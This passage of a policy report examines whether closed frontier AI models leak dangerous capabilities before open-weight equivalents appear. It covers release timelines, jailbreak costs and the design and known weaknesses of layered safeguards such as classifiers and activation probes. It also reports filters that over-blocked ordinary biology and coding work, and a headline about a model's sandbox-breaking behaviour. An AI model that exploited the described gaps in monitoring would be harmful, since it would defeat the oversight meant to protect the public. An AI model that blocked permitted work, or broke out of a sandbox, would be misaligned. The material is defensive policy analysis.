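# Misuse of frontier AI through closed APIs, jailbreaks and fine-tuning services before open weights arrive

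## What is the lag before open weights, and why might it fail to protect?

The open-weight lag is the time between the release of the first frontier AI model with a given ability and the release of the first freely downloadable model that matches it. Frontier models are the most capable AI models at a given date. The lag matters to governments and researchers because some abilities are dangerous, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or guiding a novice through making a pathogen, and a few months' warning gives defenders time to prepare. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, put the lag for cyberattack abilities at four to seven months in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026). But attackers may be able to use an ability before it becomes downloadable, because the frontier model is usually on sale throughout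 the lag.

### Models, access and safeguards

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, so others can only send the model queries. One example is Claude Opus 4.6, which the American company Anthropic released in February 2026. Anyone can download, run and alter an open-weight model, such as GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. AISI points out that a developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the means to watch for misuse, repair safeguards, choose its users or withdraw the model.

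Most businesses use closed models through an API, an interface that lets their software send requests to a model that stays on the provider's servers. A travel company's booking assistant, for instance, might pass each customer's question to OpenAI and display the reply.

Safeguards are the technical measures that stop a model from giving dangerous help. They include refusal training, which teaches the model to decline harmful requests, monitoring of what users do, and classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. A biology classifier, for example, might stop a request for help with growing a lethal virus before the main model answers it. A usage policy is the provider's rules on who may use a model and for what, together with the checks and bans that enforce them. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) records that OpenAI's early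 rules for GPT-3 allowed customers to extract keywords from a text, forbade spam and left social media posts to case-by-case review. Some providers also practise tiered access, giving users different capabilities or safeguards according to who they are. For example, a hospital laboratory might get answers on virology that an anonymous account does not.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, for example so that it writes attack software it would otherwise refuse to write. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as cyberattack or biology, so whoever finds one can reuse it instead of searching again. Developers look for such weaknesses through red-teaming, which means authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards. For example, a developer may hire an outside laboratory to attack a model before launch.

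Customers can also pay for fine-tuning, in which a provider trains its model further on a customer's data but keeps the weights. A law firm might use this to teach a model the style of its contracts. The safety worry is that the extra training may also weaken the model's refusals. In distillation, one model is trained on another's answers and gains some of its ability. The Chinese company DeepSeek offers distilled versions of its R1 reasoning model, and *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) notes that the smallest can run on a personal computer.

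The case for selling access to a model while keeping its weights predates today's chat products. Shevlane called the practice structured access: the developer offers controlled, arm's-length interactions with a system without handing out copies. He distinguished controls on use, which govern who may do what with the system, from controls on modification and reproduction, which stop users from altering or rebuilding the system to escape the controls on use. His early example was GPT-3, which OpenAI offered through an API to approved users. He excluded its predecessor, GPT-2, because OpenAI had published the smaller versions and could not control what people did with them. In his definition, users get around the rules by modifying or reproducing the system, whereas a jailbreaker leaves the model unchanged and elicits the forbidden ability through the ordinary interface.

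### Toner's adaptation buffer

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes the gap between frontier models and "proliferated" ones as an adaptation buffer, a limited time in which society knows what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can build defences against it. She recommends using that time rather than trying to stop the spread permanently.

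Toner's reasoning depends on a distinction between two kinds of policy target. A frontier target concerns whichever models are currently the best in the world. Training them takes more chips every year, so a government that wants to limit how many companies or countries can build them has something large to watch. A fixed-capability target concerns a set level of ability, such as enough skill to help a novice hack a power grid. The first model to reach that level may be enormously expensive, but the cost of reaching it again falls quickly. Toner says the hardware required often shrinks from a world-class computing cluster to a high-end gaming chip in only a couple of years. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem, because a terrorist group needs only a model good enough for its attack. She compares the falling requirements to an imaginary world in which the amount of uranium needed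 for a bomb keeps shrinking, until anybody with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion.

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) had described the mechanism behind this earlier, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. In their model, the performance a developer gets for a given investment in computation depends on the price of hardware and the efficiency of training algorithms. Both improve over time, so the investment needed to reach a fixed level of performance keeps falling, which they call the access effect. The same improvements also raise the performance the largest investor can reach, which they call the performance effect. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computation in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to offer the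 same performance for a tenth of that.

All of this concerns the cost of building a model and leaves out people who simply open an account to use one. Toner says that new frontier models are currently "kept private" while open equivalents follow months or years later. She is right about nearly every leading model if "private" refers to the weights, but wrong about most of them if it refers to use, because their developers sell access to the public. Her essay doesn't settle whether a capability has already spread once millions of people can query it through an API with safeguards.

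Other writers define the end of the lag differently. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define diffusion as the point at which a capability or system becomes available to various users, which would include a public API launch. They also list API-only release as a way to limit diffusion, because the developer can add safeguards and remove customers, though they note that jailbreaks get past many safeguards without access to the weights. Pilz and colleagues describe a critical period between the discovery of a dangerous capability and its spread, by any route, to malicious or irresponsible actors. AISI describes a preparation time that lasts until frontier capabilities may become available "without the same safeguards".

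These definitions conflict less than they seem to. Under either AISI's definition or that of Pilz and colleagues, API access leaves the buffer intact while the safeguards hold and ends it for a particular attacker when they fail against that attacker. What matters to a defender is therefore the effective lag, which is the time from a capability's first demonstration until a given attacker can use it by any route. This lag varies by attacker, so a state intelligence service and a teenager with a free account face different effective lags for the same capability in the same model.

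A closed model can even be easier to use than an open-weight one. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release, whether a component is available at all, from access, whether people have the money, hardware and skill to use it. They estimate that running Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B on one's own machines in early 2025 required at least eight top-end Nvidia chips, at an upfront cost of at least $200,000. OpenAI's closed GPT-4 cost $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a fragment of a word), and its users needed no hardware. This comparison somewhat overstates the closed model's advantage, since hosting companies also rented out Llama, at $5 per million tokens. Still, an attacker with little money could query the closed model years before he could afford to run an open one of similar size at home. In exchange, he gave up the privacy of running a model on his own hardware, because a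 provider can monitor what happens on its servers.

### The argument and what would defeat it

Put in steps, the case that the lag protects less than it seems to is this:

1. Developers make closed frontier models widely available soon after finishing them.
2. Some attackers can pay what it costs to get past the safeguards.
3. An attacker who gets past the safeguards obtains the dangerous capability.
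4. So, for those attackers, the lag ends before open weights arrive.

The conclusion follows only if the premises are true of the same capability in the same model. If one model has the most alarming ability and another has the weakest safeguards, a reader can easily combine the two into a threat that no actual model poses.

The first premise would fail if developers waited a long time between finishing a frontier model and selling it to the public, or if they confined releases to vetted customers for about as long as open developers take to catch up. Commercial incentives discourage both. The policy writer Dean Ball, excerpted in Willison (2026), argues that developers have only the few months of broad availability after release to recover their costs, before rivals catch up and margins shrink. This is evidence about motive from a critic of restricted access, and at least one developer has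 acted against that motive. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but limited it to participants in a programme called Project Glasswing, so the first premise was false for that model at that time. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), calls this "differential access" and describes the participants as a few major technology companies. According to Willison, Anthropic restricted access to give the software industry time to prepare. Anthropic reported that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and expected such capabilities to spread before long.

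Evidence against the second premise would show that defeating safeguards costs more than plausible attackers can spend, or that providers catch and ban attackers before they finish their work. It would have to cover every model with the capability in question, since an attacker will choose the weakest. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports tests by FAR.AI, a research organisation that measured the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into assisting with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. FAR.AI broke xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but failed to break Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. So the premise was true of the first two models and, within the limits of that test, unproven for the other two. A richer or more patient attacker might succeed where FAR.AI failed. The dollar figure also leaves out the skill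 required, which an ordinary criminal may lack.

The third premise fails if a jailbroken model gives worse answers than the same model would without safeguards, or if the attacker could get equally good help elsewhere. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has proposed a scale for cyberattack that covers both possibilities. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the draft scores a jailbreak's capability gain from zero to three. Zero means that the attacker gets nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer, and three means that the jailbroken model attacks about as well as one without safeguards. Because the baseline rises as other models improve, a jailbreak that scores three today would drop to zero once an open-weight model could do the same work, even if the closed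 model had not changed. This scoring suits the argument about lag because a jailbreak shortens the lag only if it gives an attacker something he could not yet download.

Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion may matter little. If a bypass appears a week before an open-weight model of equal capability, defenders lose a week. An absence of known attacks would not refute the conclusion, which is about who can use a capability, because people do not use every capability they have. Bernardi and colleagues judged in 2024 that safeguard failures had so far had relatively limited impact, but they were judging much weaker models.

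### Five dates for one capability

Much of the disagreement about the lag comes from running together dates that can lie months apart.

| Date | What happens | Who can then use the capability |
|---|---|---|
| First internal demonstration | The developer's tests show that a model has the capability | The developer's staff |
| Restricted release | The developer opens the model to chosen customers | Those customers |
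| General release | The developer opens the model to the public | Anyone with an account, within the safeguards |
| First practical bypass | An attacker gets the capability past the safeguards reliably and at a bearable price | Attackers with that skill or money, until the provider repairs the weakness or bans them |
| First open-weight equal | A developer publishes the weights of a model that matches the capability | Anyone who can run or rent the model, permanently |

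Mythos Preview illustrates the second date. From April 2026, participants could use it, at a price of $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, but the public could not. GLM-5.2 illustrates the fifth date. It matched Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short cyber tasks but only reached the level of an older model on AISI's longer simulated attacks on computer networks, so the date when a model counts as "equal" depends on the test.

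AISI's figure of four to seven months measures the time from the closed model's release to the open model's release. The effective lag starts earlier, when the developer first demonstrates the capability internally, and ends when the attacker can first use either a bypass or an open-weight equivalent. Suppose a developer finds a capability in January, gives selected customers access in February and releases the model publicly in April. A well-funded group breaks the safeguards in May, and an open-weight equivalent appears in October. By AISI's measure, the lag is six months. For the well-funded group, the effective lag is four months, and defenders outside the company have three months' warning because they first heard of the capability in February. For an attacker who can neither find nor buy a bypass, the effective lag is nine months.

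The dates need not come in this order. Many models go to the public without any restricted release, and if the safeguards hold well enough, an open-weight equivalent arrives before anyone bypasses them. In the worst order, which Pilz and colleagues foresaw, general release comes before the first demonstration of a dangerous capability. Without rigorous testing, a developer may miss the capability until the model is broadly available, including to malicious users, and an attacker may be the first to demonstrate it.

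## How fast and how widely do new frontier models reach users?

OpenAI made customers wait 525 days for unrestricted access to GPT-3 in 2020 and 2021, but it opened GPT-5 to everyone on the day it announced the model in August 2025. Some delays returned in 2026, when the newest models became good enough at cyberattacks to worry their developers. These delays have mostly lasted days or weeks.

The table shows the number of days from each model's announcement to general access, meaning the first day people could use the model just by signing up or paying. A paid subscription counts as general access because an attacker can buy one as easily as anyone else.

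| Model | Announced | Who had access that day | Days to general access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February 2019 | Anyone, but only to the smallest version | 264 for the full model |
| GPT-3 | 11 June 2020 | Developers chosen from a waiting list | 525 |
| ChatGPT | 30 November 2022 | Anyone with a free account | 0 |
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | ChatGPT subscribers, and some API customers from a waiting list | 0 in ChatGPT, 114 in the API |
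| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | Free users, subscribers and API customers | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Project Glasswing participants | No general release |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The public by 30 April | 29 at most |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | The public | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Selected organisations | 1 for the first subscribers |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 | Selected partners, mainly in cybersecurity | 13 |
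| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October 2026 | Selected cybersecurity specialists | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 November 2026 | The public | 0 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | 17 November 2026 | Subscribers and API customers | 0 |

### From GPT-2 to GPT-5

OpenAI at first published only the smallest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce deceptive text. It released larger versions in steps over the following nine months. For GPT-3, it admitted API users from a waiting list until November 2021. Even with the waiting list, tens of thousands of developers were building on the API by March 2021, according to OpenAI.

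Anyone with a free account could use ChatGPT from its first day. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 to subscribers paying $20 a month, but many API customers waited until July. Free users waited until May 2024, when OpenAI gave them limited use of a successor, GPT-4o. Some people had used an early version of GPT-4 before OpenAI announced it, through the Bing chatbot that Microsoft had opened to a limited public five weeks earlier. Microsoft disclosed this on the day GPT-4 launched.

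GPT-5 is the clearest case of launch-day access to a frontier model. Free users got it the same day as subscribers and API customers, although those who reached their message limit dropped to a smaller version.

### The restricted launches of 2026

Anthropic held back longest. Mythos Preview never had a general release, and on 9 June 2026 the company replaced it with two products built on one underlying model. As Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains, Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of Glasswing partners. So the public waited 63 days after the Mythos Preview announcement for a model of that class, and got it with the most dangerous abilities blocked. (Anthropic withdrew both models three days later, after a US government order, and brought Fable 5 back on 1 July.)

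The company kept this division in November. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) offers Fable 5.2 to all users and invites organisations in cybersecurity and biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. The restricted group has grown, though. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), business customers on the Claude Enterprise plan can also use Mythos 5.2 without joining the verification programme, through a product that scans their code for vulnerabilities. But seven months after the first Mythos announcement, a member of the public still could not simply buy a Mythos model. Seven months is the upper end of AISI's estimate of the open-weight lag in cyber, so the first premise is false for this line of models.

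Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, but within 23 days a competitor was selling a model with a similar ability. Willison (2026), in *Our evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cyber capabilities*, noted on 30 April that AISI had found GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security vulnerabilities, and that GPT-5.5 was already generally available. The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities*, cited the same result in May, along with an analysis in which a smaller and cheaper model did just as well but needed more scaffolding from the person prompting it.

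GPT-5.5's good score in AISI's tests doesn't mean that an ordinary customer could get the same help, because the model had safeguards and finding vulnerabilities is only part of an attack. But the comparison does show that one developer acting alone can do little to delay a capability, since Anthropic could decide who used Mythos Preview but not when OpenAI would sell a model of similar skill.

OpenAI's own restricted launch was much shorter. On 3 September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to a limited set of organisations and promised it to subscribers and API customers within days. The first users were business customers of its cybersecurity platform, according to Free Press Journal's *Sam Altman Apologises For 'Messy' ChatGPT-6 Astra Rollout*. A day later the model began to reach Business customers and those on the $100 and $200 Pro plans, according to Hall (2026) in *OpenAI releasing major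 upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*. Subscribers to the $20 Plus plan also began receiving it that day. Many people on all these plans waited longer because OpenAI added accounts gradually.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in stages for two reasons, according to Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex*. Astra was OpenAI's first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in the company's own scheme for rating dangerous abilities. It was also very large, and computing capacity was short. It is hard to tell how much of the delay was for safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for a "messy" rollout, and the company gave paying users an extra reset of their usage limit for every day they went without the model. Compensating users for each day of delay gives a developer a reason to keep the stages short.

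OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, shelving its public release after internal safety tests, the Wall Street Journal reported in late September. But on 29 September OpenAI released a smaller model, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it advertised as having "near-Astra intelligence" at one-fifth of Astra's API price. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol without a restricted stage. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users and API customers got both models the same day.

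This happened even though both new models had the rating that had helped justify the first Astra's staged release. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), OpenAI rated both Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. OpenAI seems to have decided that safeguards could replace the restricted access it had used in September. That may be right, but the decision then depends entirely on the second premise.

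Google now usually takes about two weeks to move a model from limited to wider release. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and gave it first to selected cybersecurity partners through Fairwind, a programme that vets organisations. Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* noted that Google had set no date for public release. On 13 October Google opened the model to developers, businesses and paying consumers. Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) covers this release under the heading "Gemini 4 Argon is now available for everyone", but Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* points out that free users still had no access.

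A more capable model, Gemini 4 Carbon, followed the same course. When Google tested it without its usual safeguards, it succeeded on 54.8% of ExploitGym, a test of exploiting software vulnerabilities, according to Mediafax's *Google lansează Gemini 4 Carbon*. Because of those abilities, Google first gave access to selected security specialists, on 28 October. It planned to extend access as it assessed the safeguards against misuse, but again set no public date. EconoTimes' *Google Broadens Gemini 4 Carbon Access With Researcher Program* (2026) reports that developers, businesses and subscribers got access on 10 November, 13 days after the specialists.

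By December 2026, every restricted model, or a successor or close relative of it, had gone on general sale. Thirteen days is about a tenth of four months, the shortest open-weight lag that AISI measured. A software company could still use the model in that time to find and repair flaws in its own software, but thirteen days is too short for a company that takes a month to install a security update.

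### A product's users and its strongest model's users

ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023, 800 million in October 2025 and 1.2 billion in September 2026. OpenAI reported two million API developers in 2023 and four million developers in 2025, although the later figure counts everyone who had ever built with its models. Anthropic reported more than 300,000 business customers in September 2025.

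Most of ChatGPT's users cannot use OpenAI's strongest model. OpenAI excluded users of the free plan and of Go, its cheapest paid plan, when it launched Astra, according to Engadget's *How to use GPT-6 Astra when it rolls out to you*. Free users never received the previous generation's GPT-5.6 Sol either, only a lighter model called Luna about a month later, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI's most powerful AI model is now available*. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI announced "GPT-6 for everyone", but it did not identify the model as Astra in its release notice.

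In February 2026, OpenAI reported more than 50 million paying consumers among more than 900 million weekly users, or about one in eighteen. If the share was the same in September, roughly 67 million people had a consumer subscription. This estimate includes Go subscribers, who could not use Astra, and leaves out employees whose companies pay for access. Those employees did not all get access at once, because Enterprise accounts had Astra switched off until an administrator enabled it.

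Subscribers also face usage limits. OpenAI estimated that Plus subscribers could send Astra 5 to 45 messages every five hours, depending on how hard the task was, and that subscribers to the $200 plan could send 100 to 900. Plus subscribers could use the model only in ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks, and Codex, a programming tool. In regular chat, the $100 plan allowed 50 messages a week.

API customers pay by the token instead, and the price is low. Suppose someone sends a model two million tokens in many short requests and gets back 200,000, roughly the length of one long book. This would have cost $75 at Mythos Preview's price and $30 at Astra's launch price. It would cost $24 with GPT-6.2 Astra and $6 with GPT-6.2 Sol, which has the same Critical rating. Carbon also cost $6 at its introductory rate, though Business Today's *Google Gemini 4 Carbon now available* says that Google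 planned to double Carbon's prices from 1 December.

These barriers keep out casual users much more than attackers. A curious teenager may never pay for the best model, but a criminal who expects to make money from an attack can afford a subscription or an API account. The figure of 1.2 billion therefore overstates how many people use the strongest model and is little help in judging which attackers can. Their access depends mainly on whether the developer sells to strangers, and by December OpenAI and Google were doing so with all their models in the table. The main exception was Anthropic's Mythos line.

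### The time inside the company

Before a model launches, only the developer's staff can use it. This period counts towards the effective lag, but developers seldom publish its exact length.

GPT-4 is the best-documented case. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and spent much of the seven months before its release testing it and training it to behave better. The equivalent period for GPT-6 Astra was probably shorter. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra*, the company rolled the model out internally "weeks before launch". Engineers used it to find the cause of slow Codex sessions, and the marketing team used it to edit video. The stage in which only selected customers had access was shorter than this internal use, lasting one day.

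The evidence for Fable 5 is only indirect. Anthropic says that in the month before launch it moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on the model's cyber safeguards. The company probably knew by then what the model could do, although its experience with Mythos Preview might have been reason enough to move the staff.

A few outsiders now see models during this period. AISI and the evaluation organisation METR tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. In June Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. Google also takes part in a voluntary US testing process. These arrangements give a government some warning, but a hospital or a small software company usually learns of a new capability when the developer announces it.

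### How far "on launch day" is true

The public could use GPT-5, Fable 5, Fable 5.2 and the GPT-6.2 models on launch day, if paid access counts. Astra, Argon and Carbon became available between one day and two weeks later. Such short delays hardly matter when measuring a lag of several months, so the first premise, launch-day access, needs only a small correction: developers sell most new frontier models to the public within two weeks of announcing them.

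The premise is weaker for the abilities that make people worry about the lag. A new Fable customer gets the model's full skill at ordinary programming on the first day, but not its full skill at cyberattacks. Fable 5.2 blocks requests to write exploits, along with most biology research, and passes them to older models, which Help Net Security identifies as Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity and Opus 5 for biology. Fable's public users can therefore reach the newest dangerous abilities on launch day only if they get past the blocks.

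OpenAI and Google also run separate programmes for security professionals, but they sell models with strong cyber abilities to the general public behind safeguards. Biological abilities have reached users with even less delay. Concern about cyberattacks led OpenAI and Google to stage their releases in 2026, but OpenAI sold GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol to subscribers on the first day with a High rating in biology and chemistry. What those customers can get from the models depends on how well the safeguards work.

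## What stands between an API user and a dangerous capability?

Suppose someone opens an API account and asks a well-defended model to write a program that breaks into a hospital's computers. The provider can stop them when they open the account, when the request arrives, while the model is answering, or in the days afterwards. The example below uses Anthropic's Claude models and combines defences the company has described for different versions.

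### From the account to the ban

A provider can check customers' identities before giving them access, and can apply stricter safeguards to those it knows little about. But it makes these checks before it knows what a customer will ask, and someone with a stolen identity may pass them.

An input classifier then checks the request before the model writes anything. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, Fable's checks also cover the files, search results and stored memories that the model reads, so they can block dangerous material that the customer never typed. An input classifier can't predict how the model will answer or distinguish a criminal from a security tester the hospital hired.

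If the request gets through, the model may still refuse it because of its training. The model can interpret complicated requests better than a small classifier can. But attackers design jailbreaks against this layer in particular, since a prompt that changes how the model interprets a request can also change whether it refuses.

While the model writes its answer, the provider can examine its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes for each token. A probe is a formula that converts those numbers into an estimate of whether the exchange is harmful. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* argues that these internal numbers are much harder for an attacker to manipulate than the model's final output. A probe can miss kinds of harm that were absent from its training examples. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. A provider can screen that text,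 but the text may omit things that influenced the answer.

An output classifier checks the answer as the model generates it and can stop it partway. This catches some dangerous answers to requests that looked innocent. It doesn't help much when a customer spreads a large project over many requests, each harmless on its own.

Reviewing traffic later can reveal attacks spread across many requests. In June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its Fable and Mythos models for 30 days, partly for this purpose (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By the time reviewers find such an attack, the attacker may already have the answers he wanted. A ban ends his access but doesn't take those answers back, and he may return under another name.

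Anthropic loosened the retention rule in September. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, some business customers could use the new model with no data retention until a replacement system was ready. Under the replacement, the customer stores the data and by default does any human review itself. For customers with no retention, Anthropic had no stored conversations to review, so it had to rely on the layers that act while the model is answering.

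### When a second layer helps

An extra layer of protection helps less the more its mistakes overlap with those of the other layers. Suppose two filters each miss one harmful request in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one request in a hundred gets past both, but if they miss the same requests, one in ten still gets through and the second filter adds expense without adding protection.

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, measured how much each layer of defence reduced harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using a sample of prompts that participants in a bug-bounty programme had written to defeat the system. A version of the model without safety training gave harmful answers to only about 16% of them, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of many questions to get past the filters. Safety training reduced the figure only slightly, to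 14%. Adding an input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%.

These averages make the defence look stronger than it is, because an attacker can keep trying and needs only one prompt that works. Attackers will look for a weakness that the layers share. The 2025 system had one, since its input classifier read only the request and its output classifier read only the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers could get exchanges past both classifiers even though the danger was easier to recognise when the request and answer were read together.

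The software around the classifiers can also be a weakness. In the 2025 test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged an answer, so one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak.

### How Anthropic trains its classifiers

Anthropic begins with a written list of rules, which it calls a constitution, for what the classifier should allow and block. The chemical weapons version allows explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then writes thousands of example requests and answers, covering both allowed and blocked content. Anthropic translates and rewords these examples and adds known jailbreaks to them, so the classifier learns to recognise the same content in many forms. When a new danger appears, the company can change the rules and generate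 new training data.

The 2025 output classifier estimates, after every token, how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. A low threshold catches more attacks but also stops more harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues' first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude's website, far too much for a commercial product. Their improved version refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the model did without classifiers, and increased the cost of running the model by 23.7%. The refusal figure is rough because it represents about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations. Bug-bounty participants spent their thousands of hours attacking the prototype, so the best evidence of strength comes from a different system than the best evidence of low refusal rates and running costs.

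Cunningham and colleagues first replaced the separate classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the request. This was harder to defeat but needed 50% more computing than the previous system. They then cut the cost by screening in two stages:

1. A probe checks every exchange. In a month-long trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic, it sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second stage.
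2. A classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, examines those exchanges. The system combines the two scores, giving 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier, and refuses the exchange if the result is too high. It refused 0.05% of all traffic.

The second stage therefore cleared more than 99 of every 100 exchanges it received. Because a flag from the probe leads only to a closer look, the probe can have a much lower threshold for flagging than a filter that refuses people directly.

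The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. For an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues calculated that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. Training the probe was harder, because each training example had a single label for the whole exchange, while the probe had to give a score after every token. Harmful answers often begin with harmless sentences, and a simple training method would have led the probe to flag those sentences too. The researchers therefore averaged its scores over 16 tokens and gave most weight in training to the places where its scores for harm were highest.

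The probe also adds a different kind of check. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing the probe with the Haiku classifier also stopped more attacks than pairing the two separate classifiers, and took less compute. The probe is only partly independent, since Anthropic trained it and the classifiers on similar examples. If the constitution left out a dangerous topic, all of them would probably miss it.

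Anthropic says that the new system adds about 1% to computing costs and refuses 87% fewer harmless requests than the original. The cost saving is real, but the 87% figure comes from comparing the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the new system's rate is about a third lower than that.

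### The safety margin

The 0.05% figure applies to a filter for a narrow set of weapons topics. Fable 5's filters cover much more, and Anthropic deliberately set them to block some requests that are probably harmless. Anthropic calls these requests the safety margin, and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. When a classifier blocks a request in one of Claude's own apps, a weaker model answers instead and the user sees a notice. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves, and until they do, blocked requests get no answer.

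Blocking many borderline requests gives a classifier a safety margin. The classifier is less likely to let a harmful request through by mistake, and a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the boundary reaches requests that were harmless anyway. Anthropic classified the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported by the end of June as minor ones of this kind.

The margin also let Anthropic sell the model sooner. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, and *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months. The margin therefore supports the first premise of the argument about lag, because it makes launch-day sales possible, but weakens the second, because it makes the dangerous abilities harder to reach.

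The safeguards also hinder legitimate users. At launch they intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but some users were blocked far more than others. Someone drafting contracts might never see a block, while a biologist could hardly use the model for work. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5's score on a set of graduate-level science questions fell from 93.18% to 55.56% in independent testing affected by the safeguards. The classifier that Anthropic added before the July relaunch flagged more routine coding and debugging, and it-daily's *Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5* describes users complaining that the filters blocked many software tasks.

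At first Anthropic also hid one set of safeguards, which applied to requests about developing advanced AI models. After complaints it apologised and made them visible, Fortune (2026) reported. Visible blocks are fairer to customers, but they also let an attacker see which attempts have failed.

The company has since narrowed the margin. An August update reduced biology blocks by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and educational questions. Fable 5.1, released in September, had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool, partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards were still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5, a less capable model.

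### Why most flags are false

Even a very accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when harmful requests are rare. As an illustration, with invented numbers, suppose that one request in a million is harmful. A filter catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Out of a billion requests, the result is:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 990 | 10 | 1,000 |
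| Harmless | 999,999 | 998,999,001 | 999,999,000 |

About a million requests are flagged, and 990 of them are harmful, or roughly one in a thousand. Catching every harmful request instead of 99% would barely change that share. Cutting the rate of false flags by 90% would raise it to about one in a hundred.

If each flag came from a different customer and the provider banned customers at their first flag, it would ban about a thousand innocent people for each attacker. If a person reviewed every flag instead, at two minutes each, they would work for about 34 hours to find one harmful request, and would probably be reading carelessly by then.

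A provider can still block a request on a single flag, because a customer who is wrongly blocked usually loses one answer. A ban needs more evidence, because a wrong one might shut down a company's product. One way to get that evidence is to send flagged requests to a second filter. If that filter also caught 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flagged only 1% of the harmless ones it received, about one in eleven of the requests still flagged would be harmful. This works only if the second filter doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

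The provider can also look for customers with several flags, but false flags don't fall at random. If they did, an honest customer who made a hundred requests would have less than one chance in 6,000 of getting three or more. In practice, a toxicologist or a security tester may trigger the filter all day, while a careful attacker who makes few requests may trigger it once. A reviewer therefore has to find out what the customer does for a living and what the requests were for, and the provider may know neither.

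### Why cybersecurity is harder to filter than biological weapons

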